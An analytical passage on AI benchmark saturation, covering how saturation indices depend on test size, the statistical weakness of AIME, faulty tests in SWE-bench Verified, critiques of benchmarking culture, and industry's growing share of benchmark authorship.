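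Their index also counts a tie at a low score as saturation, so some of the newer benchmarks it counts as saturated may be too hard for current models, or too noisy, rather than too easy.

The team found that benchmarks with more questions were less saturated and recommended larger test sets. Some of this result follows from the formula for the saturation index. If the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 88%, the index is 0.98 with 100 questions and 0.13 with a million. More questions make it easier to detect a real difference between models, but the correlation is not independent evidence that large benchmarks last longer.

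Hiding the test questions did not appear to reduce saturation either, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to rule out a benefit. Benchmarks written by experts seemed less saturated than others of similar age, though these groups were also small. English-only benchmarks were more saturated than multilingual ones, probably because they were 16 months older on average.

AIME, companies' favourite test, is especially poor at separating good models because it has only 30 questions a year. By the usual calculation, two models scoring around 90% would have to differ by roughly 15 percentage points before one could be confident that the better score was not luck. Developers often run a model many times and average the results, which removes some of the randomness in its answers but not the uncertainty that comes from having so few questions.

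Scores can also stop rising because the benchmark is faulty. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, many of the tasks models most often failed had tests that rejected working solutions. Developers who kept pursuing the last few points would have been optimising for those faulty tests.

When models saturate a benchmark, researchers usually write a harder one. In *State-of-the-Art*, a commentary on the culture of benchmarking, Campolo (2025) argues that this keeps attention on small improvements over the current best model and away from disputes about where the field should go. Campolo also cites the linguist Mark Liberman, who compared the cycle of training and testing to gambling and called it "addictive" because researchers get an unambiguous result almost at once. Campolo offers both ideas as hypotheses and does not test them.

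Lotfi and colleagues write that recent analyses "confirm that benchmarks steer agendas". One work they cite for this, a study by Akhtar and colleagues, measured saturation and did not examine what researchers worked on afterwards. Lotfi and colleagues also describe saturation as the norm, but the study found it in just under half of the benchmarks. They add that the leading benchmarks had largely saturated by mid-2026. This observation is more recent than the study's data, and it fits the rapid turnover in company announcements, where 71.9% of the benchmarks were no more than about three years old.

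A benchmark that saturates quickly probably influences research differently from one that lasts. Researchers had time to develop several generations of networks on ImageNet, learning from each other's entries every year. A test that saturates within two years leaves little time for that, but it can still draw attention to a subject, particularly if a new version replaces it, as AIME 2025 replaced AIME 2024.

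Rapid turnover also gives more influence to whoever writes the replacements. Among the benchmarks that Western developers highlighted, 52.3% of authors worked in industry, and the share was 64.5% for those published in 2025. Across all eleven developers, 36 benchmarks came at least partly from a company that then used them to evaluate its own models, and just over half of these were published in 2025. Companies may therefore be writing more of the benchmarks they compete on, but the comparison may exaggerate this trend because older benchmarks were counted only if they had remained popular for years.
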